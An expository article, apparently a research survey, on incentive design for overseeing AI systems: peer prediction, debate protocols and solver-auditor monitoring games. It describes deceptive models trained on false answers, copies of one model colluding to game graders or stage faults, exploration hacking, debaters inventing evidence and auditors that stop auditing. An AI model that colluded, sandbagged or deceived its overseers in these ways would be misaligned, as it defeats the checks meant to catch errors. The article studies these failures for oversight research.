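Paying for simple agreement works less well when there are more than two possible grades. On a five-point scale, a grader who thinks an essay deserves a 1 may expect others to give it a 1 or a 2, so graders could earn more by all reporting 1 whenever they think an essay deserves either grade. Shnayder and colleagues examined 325,523 peer assessments by students in 17 online courses. The condition that rules out merging grades in this way held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

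Their remedy, called correlated agreement, also rewards pairs of different grades that tend to occur together. For grades *i* and *j*, let

Δ(*i*, *j*) = P(*i*, *j*) − P(*i*)P(*j*),

where P(*i*, *j*) is the probability that honest graders give *i* and *j* to the same task. A pair counts as a match if Δ is positive. The developer pays 1 for a match on the shared task and deducts 1 for a match on the mismatched tasks.

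Honest graders then earn the sum of all the positive entries of Δ on average, and no other pair of strategies can earn more. A grader who ignores the tasks earns zero on average, because every row and column of Δ sums to zero. Shnayder and colleagues call this property informed truthfulness. Some graders who misreport can still earn as much as honest ones, because the method can't distinguish labels such as "ape" and "monkey" if they match the same set of other labels.

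The developer needs to know only which pairs of grades are positively correlated, not how strongly. It can also estimate these pairs from half of the tasks and apply the result to the other half. This version requires no prior knowledge of the correlations, but honest grading is then only approximately optimal, and the number of tasks required grows with the cube of the number of possible grades.

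### Kong's determinant score

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, removes the need for estimation. If each task has *C* possible answers, the method needs at least 2*C* tasks, or four for pass-or-fail grading. The developer splits the tasks into two groups of at least *C* tasks and makes a table for each group that counts every combination of the two graders' answers. With *M*₁ and *M*₂ for these tables, the payment is

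det(*M*₁) × det(*M*₂),

and a grader with several peers receives the sum over all of them. For pass-or-fail grading, the determinant is the number of tasks both passed times the number both failed, minus the product of the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the graders both pass three answers in the first group, both fail two and disagree on one. The determinant is 3 × 2 − 1 × 0 = 6. If the second group has two joint passes, two joint fails and one disagreement of each kind, its determinant is 3 and the payment is 18. If either grader passes everything, both determinants are zero.

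The average payment is proportional to the square of the determinant of the true probabilities. Misreporting multiplies that determinant by a number between −1 and 1, so it can never raise the average payment. For example, a grader who passes half of the faulty answers she notices halves the determinant and earns, on average, a quarter of the honest amount. Honesty is therefore a best choice whatever the others do, and no combination of strategies pays more on average than everyone being honest. The only lie that doesn't lower the average payment is a consistent relabelling, such as swapping every "pass" and "fail".

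Earlier methods scored the relationship between reports using quantities such as Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* (2026) explains that no exact, unbiased score of this kind exists for a fixed number of tasks. The determinant avoids this problem because its square is a polynomial in the probabilities.

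The theorem holds with batches of only four tasks, but batches that small are hardly practical for paying real graders. With the graders from the earlier example, the payment is zero in 95% of batches, +1 in 2.8% and −1 in 2.1%. To pay $10 per batch on average, the developer would have to make each unit worth more than $1,500, and graders would sometimes owe that much. Larger batches make the payment steadier.

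The theorem also concerns honest reporting by graders who have already formed an opinion. If a grader reads a random half of the tasks and flips a coin for the others, both graders' average payment falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. A careful grader with a careless partner may therefore find that the payment no longer justifies the effort of reading. Kong accepts that no such method can motivate a grader to make an effort when no other grader does.

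### What happens when graders coordinate

Kong assumes that the tasks are independent and look alike in advance, that each grader treats every task the same way, and that graders don't communicate. A grader who sees the whole batch at once can easily violate the second condition. For instance, they might pass one answer just to avoid failing them all.

In *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, Frongillo (2026) proves that honesty remains an equilibrium of Kong's method even if graders can base each report on the whole batch. But a grader can now earn more by reporting dishonestly if the others do too. Suppose two graders always see the same thing, with H and L equally likely. Honest reports on four tasks earn 1/4 on average, but if both graders ignore the tasks and report H, L, H, L, they earn 1 every time.

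Giving each grader the tasks in a separate random order, as Kong specifies, prevents this trick because the two patterns no longer line up. Random ordering does not help if the graders rely on something they can both see in the task. Suppose both pass every long answer and fail every short one, and half of the answers are long. They agree on every shared task and on half of the mismatched ones, so correlated agreement pays them 0.50 per shared task, compared with 0.08 for honest work. Under Kong's method, their average payment is about 39 times what honest graders receive.

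Graders don't need to conspire to grade by length, since it is an obvious cue. Two AI graders built on the same model might share this habit from the start. Shnayder and colleagues mention a proposal to compare a random fraction of reports with the truth, but the developer would then still need check questions for at least part of the work.

### Peer prediction for language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and evaluate AI models. (This is Micah Carroll, not the economist who proved the theorem on linear contracts.) A model called the expert estimates how likely one participant's answer is, first on its own and then after reading another participant's answer. The participant who supplied the second answer, called the source, scores

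log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 20% to 50%, the score is about 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 10%, the score is −0.69. The expert doesn't have to know the right answer. The developer doesn't have to know the participants' beliefs, although it does in the example by Bergemann and colleagues.

Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models share the same prior beliefs, everyone being honest is an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher average score. They also prove that honesty is approximately optimal when beliefs differ, as long as there are enough participants and experts from the same varied population and their beliefs don't differ too much.

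For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 subjects and hid the answer key. The participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, with one copy instructed to deceive. The expert had only 135 million parameters. The researchers first made a model deceptive by training it on 50,000 false answers, then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This second round of training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on pairs chosen by a 7-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

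In evaluations, direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert relies more on the source because it can't work out the answer alone, so a misleading source does more damage to the expert's predictions and to its own score.

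The results vary between models. In tests with one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model, the honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of questions, depending on the expert and the participants. A stronger expert can also produce less accurate scores. In one comparison, the correlation between scores and correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter expert and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter expert. Qiu and colleagues recommend testing several experts on a small set of questions with known answers to choose the expert.

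The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across areas of mathematics, 0.02 for the humanities and −0.56 for general knowledge. Peer prediction may therefore work poorly for a developer that wants to use it because a subject is contentious.

The theorems cover a participant who deceives alone. In a test with four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a 360-million-parameter expert, a participant that switched to honesty on its own generally gained, even when the other three were deceptive. A developer that fills the pool with copies of one model may face a deceptive majority from the start, because whatever makes one copy deceive is likely to affect them all.

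## Setting the payoffs in AI debate

Peer prediction compares reports from graders who never answer one another. In AI debate the two sides do answer each other, so a judge who could not find a flaw alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the basic game:

1. Two AI models see a question, and each states an answer. The answers may be the same.
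2. The models take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the debate and picks the winner.
4. The payoffs are zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. The winner might get +1 and the loser −1.

In their example, two models called Alice and Bob debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that is easy to settle, rather than compare every feature of both places.

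### Why honesty might win

Debate depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and his co-authors say that only experiments can show whether this holds in a given setting, but they also give a theoretical reason for hope. If both models play perfectly, a judge who can only make quick checks can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time.

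For example, suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below one billion. She must also state how many lie in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and Bob picks a half that is wrong. Alice then divides that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

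In an early experiment with images of handwritten digits, the judge was a small program that saw only six pixels of each image. With random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. That fell to 74.4% when the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and could win with any wrong answer. The debaters were not trained. They searched for good moves with full access to the judge, so the experiment shows what strong play achieves but not what training would produce.

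### When a rebuttal costs more than a lie

In the prime number example, Alice can lie by making up a total. If Bob has to count one number at a time, he must go through 500 million numbers to find out which half is wrong. The PSPACE theorem does not account for this work because it assumes both models have unlimited computing power.

A liar can also choose an argument that takes a lot of computation to rebut. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. She divides the range where the smaller factor must lie into ten intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor. Both models can use a fast test to check that the number isn't prime, so they know one of the ten claims is false. But no known method finds the factor in a reasonable time.

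If Bob has to guess, he picks the right interval 10% of the time, and Alice's expected payoff from lying is 0.9 − 0.1 = +0.80. If Alice divides the chosen interval into ten again, Bob's chance falls to 1%. Beth Barnes described this problem in 2020 after seeing it in debates between people, and she called such arguments obfuscated. The developer can't solve the problem by letting Bob win whenever he says he suspects a flaw, because Bob could also say that about a true claim.

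### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, limit the work an honest debater has to do. Their simplest version goes as follows:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down every step, so that a person with enough time could check the whole argument.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step. Alice wins if it is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

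The judge can also question separate copies of each model that cannot communicate, which makes it harder for a dishonest model to keep its answers consistent. For a task of *T* steps, the honest model's work grows in proportion to *T* log *T*, while the number of human judgements stays fixed. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that the honest side always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, so the developer doesn't need to know how much effort a dishonest model could put into its lies.

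A second version allows for disagreement between human raters. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn and leaves out a study because she thinks its methods are flawed. She has to state how likely a rater is to agree with her, say 75%. If Bob challenges that estimate, the developer asks a group of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%. The honest side wins at least 60% of these debates, and the developer can raise that figure by repeating the debate and taking the majority result.

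This version requires that small errors don't build up. If the probabilities of all the individual judgements shift by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than *K* points. The number of human judgements grows with *K*², so the method saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of *T*, which is 1,000 for a million steps. The constants in the proof are also so large that settling one challenge would take about 20 million ratings even if *K* is 1, so a real programme would have to accept a weaker guarantee.

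The protocol covers only tasks that have a complete argument a person could check. It also assumes that the models can predict human judgements accurately and that those judgements are sound.

### Prover-estimator debate

Writing out a complete argument takes a lot of work. For a large program, Alice would have to document why every piece of code works. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement by having Bob estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true, instead of finding the flaw. The details here follow a July 2026 revision, which corrected an error in the main theorem.

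1. Alice, the prover, says whether a claim is true. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true. The protocol makes a random draw with that probability, and Alice earns a small opening reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right, and divides the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for every combination of true and false subclaims.
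4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the claim would then be true. Alice gains if Bob's earlier probability was off in the direction she named, and loses if it was off in the other direction.
5. Alice picks a subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round.
6. In the last round, the judge's verdict takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

Bob's payoff is always the negative of Alice's. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the judge's verdict at the end counts the most.

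Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works, and Alice truthfully claims that most of them do. Bob can make this claim look false only by casting doubt on at least ten of the 40. If he spreads the doubt evenly, he has to cast doubt on each of the 40 with a probability of at least 25%. An error of 100 percentage points in the estimate for the main claim therefore requires an error of at least 25 points for some study. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the subclaims can change the probability of the conclusion by at most ρε, so ρ is 4 in this example.

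With one round of subclaims, the opening reward is worth 1/16, the consistency check in step 4 has a weight of 1/4, and the judge's verdict has a weight of 1. The table shows what an honest Alice earns on average.

| What Bob does | Opening reward | Consistency check | Judge's verdict | Alice's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives accurate probabilities throughout | 0.0625 | 0 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Gives the main claim 20%, then accurate probabilities for the studies | 0.0125 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.2125 |
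| Gives the main claim 20%, then doubts the studies just enough to match | 0.0125 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.2125 |

Bob loses an extra 0.15 by lying, whether he drops the lie halfway or keeps it up until the judge exposes it.

Now suppose Alice lies about the large number. Bob says that it is not prime and that exactly one of the ten intervals contains a factor, with each interval equally likely. He therefore gives each of Alice's subclaims a 90% chance of being true. His probabilities are consistent, so Alice earns nothing in the opening or the consistency check. If she picks an interval at random and says that 90% is too low, and the judge can check that interval, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten. Her average gain is therefore zero, even though Bob does not know which interval contains the factor.

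### What the theorem guarantees

For an argument with *d* rounds of subclaims, an honest Alice who can answer every subclaim and whose argument is ρ-stable earns at least

1/ρ^(*d*+1)

on average, whatever Bob does. If Alice gives the right answer to only a share *s* of questions, there is a strategy for Bob that holds her average payoff to at most

*s*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η,

where η is an error that Bob can make smaller by doing more work. His work stays within a fixed multiple of Alice's for a given number of subclaims and rounds. Lying therefore costs Alice money even when neither model can locate the flaw.

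The second guarantee doesn't require stability. If Alice has only unstable arguments for a true answer, the protocol may reject that answer, but it doesn't reward her for a false one.

The developer still has to choose ρ in advance, because ρ determines the size of the rewards. With five rounds, an honest Alice is guaranteed a reward of only about 0.00024 if ρ is 4, and 0.000001 if ρ is 10. The choice of ρ also affects training. If every claim has ten subclaims and Bob chooses among them at random for five rounds, he finds a single flaw about once in 100,000 debates. With a ρ of 4, the developer would need on the order of 1,000 debates to see a useful training signal.

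The ρ of an argument with *q* subclaims is at most *q*, and it equals *q* if every subclaim has to be true, as in a mathematical proof. The protocol is little better than random checking for such arguments. Barnes made this objection in comments on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a plain-language account of the protocol. She argued that the original stability condition excluded any argument in which errors can accumulate. She added that the developer could always protect itself by ignoring arguments that might be obfuscated, so the harder problem is to accept the honest ones. Her objection still applies to the corrected definition, although proofs now earn a weak reward instead of being excluded. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that models could prove mathematical subclaims in a form that a computer can check, and use debate for the rest.

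Arguments with many independent pieces of evidence are more stable, but the bound on Bob's work grows about eightfold with each additional subclaim. Alice therefore could not present 60 studies at once. She would have to present them in small groups over more rounds, which reduces the honest reward.

Bob also needs to know roughly what Alice knows. In the same comments, Irving explained that the theorem assumes both models have the same abilities, as if they were copies of one model. A stronger Alice might recognise errors in Bob's probabilities that Bob could not avoid.

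### If the judge is confused

Kovařík (2020), in *AI Unsafety via Non-Zero-Sum Debate*, argues that penalising both models when a debate ends in confusion would give them a reason to hide flaws. A developer might prefer such a penalty to encourage the models to be clear, since zero-sum payoffs may seem needlessly hostile.

In his example, a model notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in its opponent's answer. Naming the flaw would raise the model's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. Suppose the model would win 50% of the time without naming the flaw, and 55% of the time if it names the flaw and the judge isn't confused. Let a win be worth +1 and a loss −1.

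| | Wins | Loses | Judge confused | Payoff if confusion is a draw | Payoff if both lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Name the flaw | 49.5% | 40.5% | 10% | +0.09 | −0.01 |

If confusion counts as a draw worth 0, the model names the flaw. If both sides lose, it stays silent and the judge never hears about a fatal problem. In general, when both lose, naming a flaw pays only if it raises the chance of winning by more than

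*c*/(2(1 − *c*)),

where *c* is the chance of confusion. The threshold is 5.6 points at a 10% chance and 21.4 points at 30%. With draws, any improvement in the chance of winning is enough, so the developer doesn't need to know how easily its judges get confused.

The result depends on whether the 5 points already include the effect of the confusion. If they do, the model wins 55% of all debates and loses 35%, so naming the flaw has an expected payoff of +0.20 when the remaining 10% are scored as draws and +0.10 when they are scored as losses for both sides. In that case, the double-loss penalty weakens the incentive to name the flaw but doesn't reverse it.

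Zero-sum payoffs don't rule out cooperation. A commenter on Kovařík's post pointed out that two trained models might each pursue a goal slightly different from winning, and could then cooperate to achieve both goals. Kovařík replied that a developer has to solve the problem of mismatched goals even for a single model, so it is separate from debate design. The commenter added that models with opposite goals might also cooperate if they disagreed about the facts. Kovařík agreed, but thought that using two copies of the same model would prevent most such cases.

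### The case for non-zero-sum payoffs

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* (Demski, 2020) proposes a different system, in which the judge scores each statement as soon as a model makes it. A model gains 1 point for convincingly refuting the previous statement, and the model it refutes loses 2. Either model can concede at any time.

The larger penalty should encourage a model to concede instead of defending a lie with more lies. Suppose a false refutation always convinces the judge at first, but the opponent then exposes it unless the debate ends first, which has a 10% chance. With a penalty of 1, another lie would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on average. With a penalty of 2, it would earn 1 − 1.8 = −0.8, so conceding would be better.

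But the same penalty can deter an honest model from speaking up. If an honest refutation succeeds 60% of the time and the opponent has a 35% chance of refuting it with a lie, speaking up earns 0.60 − 0.70 = −0.10. The honest model would concede, leaving the original lie unchallenged. Demski accepts that his game has dishonest equilibria and that it might be hard to train models to reach the honest one. After a discussion with a reader, he also acknowledged that he had given little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. If a liar can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell honest play from dishonest play under either zero-sum or non-zero-sum scoring.

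His second reason was that the developer might one day be able to detect lying inside a model and penalise it directly. He argued that this penalty would interfere with training in a zero-sum debate, where one side is supposed to lie. The objection is weaker against the original game, where both models may give the same answer and neither has to defend a false one.

More recently, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) argued for shared payoffs in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* They prove that competitive debate always has an equilibrium in which the models' messages reveal nothing about the answer. If the judge ignores both sides, neither gains by saying anything useful. Competition alone therefore does not guarantee that a judge will do better with a debate than without one. Chen and colleagues propose paying both models for the information their messages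 add.

Their theory ranks collaborative debate above competitive debate, but it compares the best collaborative equilibrium with the worst competitive one. The proposed reward is also hard to calculate, because measuring how much a message reveals about the right answer requires knowing that answer.

Chen and colleagues told models how to behave and did not train them with the payoffs. Six pairs of models looked for mistakes in another model's work. For four pairs, competitive debate scored 14 to 45 points below the better model working alone, on a scale that mainly rewards finding every mistake. Competing models invented evidence and overstated their case. Collaborative debate was the only kind that beat the better model on average. This is good evidence about the effects of instructions, but a model that cooperates when asked may not do so after training on a shared reward.

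### Choosing a winner when arguments are private

The judge's rule for picking a winner matters as much as the size of the payoffs. In *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, Heckett and Conitzer (2025) study a judge who can check whether an argument is true but doesn't know how many true arguments each side has. Their example is a politician who wants to know whether minimum wage increases have helped or hurt economic productivity. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and eight support the other. Two economists know all the cases, but each wants to win, and the politician has time to check only a few.

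If each economist submits one true case, the politician learns nothing from the fact that both could find one. Heckett and Conitzer's rule uses the larger side's greater choice:

1. The judge publishes a random ranking of all possible arguments.
2. Each side submits one argument without seeing the other's.
3. The judge checks that both are true and picks the side whose argument has the higher rank.

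Each side does best by submitting its highest-ranked true argument, whatever the other side has. The rule is detail-free because the judge doesn't need to estimate how many arguments either side could make. If the right side has 32 arguments and the wrong side has eight, the wrong side has the top-ranked one 8/40 = 20% of the time.

The judge can do much better by asking for four cases at once and ranking the sets of four. The right side can form 35,960 such sets and the wrong side only 70, so the wrong side wins about 0.2% of the time. In general, the error falls in proportion to 1/*R*, where *R* is the number of arguments available to the right side divided by the number available to the wrong side. Heckett and Conitzer construct a case in which no rule can make the error fall faster.

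If both sides know each other's arguments, the judge can instead highlight a random selection of them and favour those over the rest. The error then falls faster than any power of 1/*R*. A perfect rule is harder to find, since even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it quickly in every case.

Limited search time can weaken the random ranking. If the right side has time to find only 16 of its 32 cases while the wrong side finds all eight, the error rises from 0.2% to 3.7% with sets of four, and from 20% to 33% with single cases. The rule also measures how many true arguments a side has, not how much they matter. An AI model that could produce thousands of true but trivial points for a false conclusion would usually win.

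### What happened when researchers trained the models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models with a version of prover-estimator debate. The models answered multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Both roles started from the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the researchers also tried versions with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. Larger models acted as the judge.

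Guan and Hou trained the estimator and the prover for up to 100 rounds. They updated the estimator every round to bring its probabilities closer to the judge's verdicts. They updated the prover every fifth round, or at most about 20 times. The prover's reward increased when it exposed errors in the estimator's probabilities and when the debate led to the right answer.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the estimator gave every claim a probability close to 50%, and the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the original claim. The larger models did no better, although the 8-billion-parameter one took four days to complete 120 rounds.

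Guan and Hou describe this as a collapse into uninformative play and conclude that good incentives at equilibrium may be impossible to learn with standard training. They say the result does not refute the theory. The prover hardly changed from its starting point, so the experiment gives little evidence about how the payoffs would affect a model that did learn. The estimator's training reward also differed from the zero-sum payoff in the theorem. The debates were short and did not test obfuscated arguments.

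Other experiments have been more encouraging. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 in which debate made human or AI judges more accurate. They note exceptions where the debates had fewer rounds or the debaters knew little more than the judge. Chen and colleagues report that in one of the successful studies, models were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer. In another, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to win debates, and the judge became more accurate. These studies support the claim that refuting a lie can be easier than telling one, at least for questions with known answers.

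Making work easy to check can also make it less accurate. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, address this problem in a related method that trains models to satisfy a weaker checker. They propose training a separate model to put the solutions into checkable form.

### Getting from equilibrium to training

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice settles on a strategy first and Bob then responds as well as he can, Alice answers more than a 1 − 5ε fraction of questions correctly at equilibrium. If ε is 1%, ρ is 4 and there are five rounds, she is right more than 95% of the time. This guarantee requires that her arguments be unstable, or beyond her ability to prove, on no more than about one question in 400,000. Training also has to bring each model to within about 0.0000024 of its best possible payoff, a gap so small that a real training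 process would have trouble even measuring it.

The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct the strategy by repeatedly correcting Bob's probabilities, but each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. They recommend updating Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that Alice always faces a strong opponent. Guan and Hou followed this advice, but their estimator remained weak.

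A model might also avoid good strategies on purpose. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. For example, a model might never try an effective counterargument because it does not want training to reinforce that argument. Their paper sketches a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and the company must show four things:

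- Training has brought the agent close to equilibrium.
- At equilibrium, the agent is wrong or dishonest in only a small share of cases.
- Continued training during use keeps that share small.
- The remaining errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

The fourth condition limits where the company can use the agent. In the sketch, the agent works in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours at a time, sends back a report, and starts afresh after the company resets the data centre. One catastrophic action would invalidate the argument, even if the agent was very honest on average. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can yet make a strong case of this kind, partly because nobody knows how to rule out exploration hacking.

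They suggest several tests for it, one of which uses the payoffs directly. The developer stops training Alice and continues to train Bob against her. If Alice's payoff falls sharply, Bob had not yet found his best response, so the earlier result was weak evidence about her honesty. If her payoff stays the same, that is some evidence that training reached an equilibrium. But if Bob is a copy of Alice, he may be avoiding the same arguments she does.

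## Paying AI monitors and outside auditors

Debate needs an opponent for every answer, so a developer with millions of answers to check may prefer to train one model to do the work and another to decide which answers to inspect more closely. Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, call the first model the solver and the second the auditor. Their approach draws on the economics of crime, in which an offender weighs the gain from an offence against the chance of getting caught and the penalty, and enforcers need incentives too.

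### A game between a solver and an auditor

The solver either behaves or misbehaves, for instance by bluffing when it doesn't know the answer. The auditor either lets the answer pass or audits it, which triggers a verdict from a judge or a debate. We assume for now that the verdict is always right.

- The solver loses 2 if the auditor catches it misbehaving. This is the gap between its normal reward and its reward after a bad verdict. Misbehaving is worth an extra 0.5 to the solver, caught or not. This temptation can come from earlier training that favoured plausible answers over admissions of doubt.
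- The auditor earns 1 for a catch. Each audit costs it 0.1, and it pays a further 0.5 if the answer was fine.

Let *p* be the chance that the solver behaves and *q* the chance that the auditor audits. Misbehaving gains the solver 0.5 and costs it 2*q* on average, so it prefers to behave if *q* is above 25%. An audit earns the auditor

(1 − *p*) − 0.5*p* − 0.1,

which is positive if *p* is below 60%.

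If the solver always behaves, the auditor loses 0.6 on every audit and stops. The solver then misbehaves, the auditor starts again, and the solver goes back to behaving. The only equilibrium is one in which both act at random and each leaves the other indifferent:

*p* = (catch reward − audit cost) / (catch reward + false-alarm penalty) = 0.9/1.5 = 60%

*q* = temptation / gap = 0.5/2 = 25%.

| Change | Solver behaves | Auditor audits | Answers that are bad and unaudited |
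|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 25% | 30% |
| Gap doubled to 4 | 60% | 12.5% | 35% |
| Temptation doubled to 1 | 60% | 50% | 20% |
| Audit cost raised to 0.4 | 40% | 25% | 45% |
| Catch reward raised to 5.5 | 90% | 25% | 7.5% |

Doubling the gap does not improve behaviour, because the auditor responds by auditing half as often. More bad answers then get through unaudited. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the same argument about criminals in a 1990 article, *Penalty has no impact on crime*.

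### Which unknown costs matter

The developer chooses the rewards but may not know the solver's temptation or the auditor's costs. A wrong estimate of the temptation changes how often the auditor audits but leaves the solver's behaviour at 60%, as long as the temptation stays below the gap. If the temptation exceeds the gap, the solver misbehaves even when the auditor checks everything. So the developer only needs to know an upper limit on the temptation.

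The auditor's costs matter much more because they determine how often the solver behaves well. If an audit could cost anything from 0.1 to 0.4, a catch reward of 1.75 guarantees good behaviour at least 60% of the time, and 73% if the cost is 0.1. A developer should expect this cost to change, since a new model may write longer or more complicated answers.

Collusion, a risk Agarwal and colleagues mention, is one of two limits on how far the developer can raise the catch reward. At a catch reward of 5.5, a deliberate fault followed by a catch earns the two models 3.9 more in total than a good answer that nobody audits. Two copies of one model that cared about their combined reward would stage such faults. A gap above 5.9 would remove the gain, so a large gap can still be useful.

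The other limit comes from the judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge condemns 80% of bad answers and 10% of good ones, and the auditor pays the false-alarm penalty whenever the judge clears an answer. With a catch reward of 1, the equilibrium audit rate rises to about 36%, and the solver behaves 57% of the time. With a catch reward above 5.5, the auditor profits from flagging every answer, even if all of them are good, because the judge wrongly condemns enough of them. The solver then always behaves, but the developer has to pay for a verdict on every answer.

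Random review makes the scheme less dependent on the auditor. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending the judge every flagged answer and a random share of the others, and penalising both models for a fault that the auditor missed. Even if the auditor stops flagging, having a perfect judge review 5% of answers deters misbehaviour when the gap is above 10, since 5% of 10 equals the temptation of 0.5. With the imperfect judge, the gap must exceed about 14.3.

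An auditor can still defeat this by flagging every good answer and no bad ones. The judge then condemns 10% of the good answers but only 4% of the bad ones, so the solver does better by misbehaving.

### What happened when researchers trained both models

The equilibrium is also hard to reach through training. Models adjust gradually, and Agarwal and colleagues point out that such adjustment does not generally converge to the mixed equilibrium. They therefore changed the rewards during training to try to keep the solver well behaved and audits rare, even though that combination is not an equilibrium.

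Both models in their experiment started as Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding model with 7 billion parameters. The solver wrote a Python program or declined the task. The auditor then approved the program or wrote a single test that it predicted the program would fail. The researchers ran the program on known tests to find out which model was right.

They scored each outcome by its value to the developer: 1 for a correct program that the auditor passed, 0.5 for a caught bug, 0.1 for declining, −0.3 for a false alarm and −1 for a missed bug. After each of 80 rounds, a controller chose one of eight reward tables for the next round. It favoured tables that had led to high scores but kept testing those whose scores were still uncertain.

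The researchers compared this method with three others that used the same total number of training steps. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong programs divided by the number of all responses, including those where the solver declined.

| Training method | Hallucinations on 200 held-out tasks |
|---|---|
| Changing rewards | 28.6% |
| Fixed rewards, detailed table | 59.8% |
| Fixed rewards, right or wrong only | 60.8% |
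| Solver trained alone | 62.2% |

The hallucination rate before training was 61.9%. Changing the rewards reduced hallucinations by 52% compared with the best alternative. On 400 tasks from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, the rate was 56.75%, 32% lower than the 84% for the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards.

The run with the detailed fixed table failed as the game predicts. As the solver improved, audits became unprofitable for the auditor, and by round 46 it declined to test 99.7% of the time. The missed bugs kept the value to the developer negative throughout.

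Most of the reduction in hallucinations seems to come from declining tasks rather than writing better programs. When forced to attempt every LiveCodeBench task, the trained solver failed 85% of them, about the same as the original model. It chose well which tasks to decline, since it failed 99% of those when forced to try. But it declined so often that it solved fewer tasks overall than the model trained with right-or-wrong rewards, and its value to the developer on LiveCodeBench was lower than the original model's.

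Agarwal and colleagues trained each version only once. They also compared the controller with only two fixed tables, so another fixed table might work just as well. Programs are unusually easy to judge, and a developer could not count on equally reliable verdicts on a medical explanation or a safety plan.

### A weak monitor with its own bias

In another run, a 3-billion-parameter auditor paired with the 7-billion-parameter solver also reached a positive value. A developer may want to go further and let a weaker model set the limits or rewards for a stronger one, but the weaker model could then use this power for its own purposes.

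Bergemann and colleagues study this problem in their spending-cap setting, where a strong agent buys computing time for an audit that needs up to $1,000 worth. Neither the developer nor the monitor knows how much the audit needs, but the monitor can see the agent's bias, perhaps by reading its reasoning. Suppose the agent either has no bias or wants to overspend by $300, and the monitor would like it to overspend by $100. The table gives the developer's typical error (the square root of the average squared error).

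| What the monitor may do | Agent has no bias | Agent's bias is $300 |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent's choice or impose $500 | $0 | $300 |
| Choose which amounts to permit | $52 | $252 |
| Choose the agent's rewards | $100 | $100 |

A monitor that controls the rewards can steer the agent exactly, but will steer it towards the monitor's own preference. If the developer's loss is the squared error, giving the monitor this control is best when the agent has more than a 12% chance of being biased. Below 9%, it is better to let the monitor only approve or reject.

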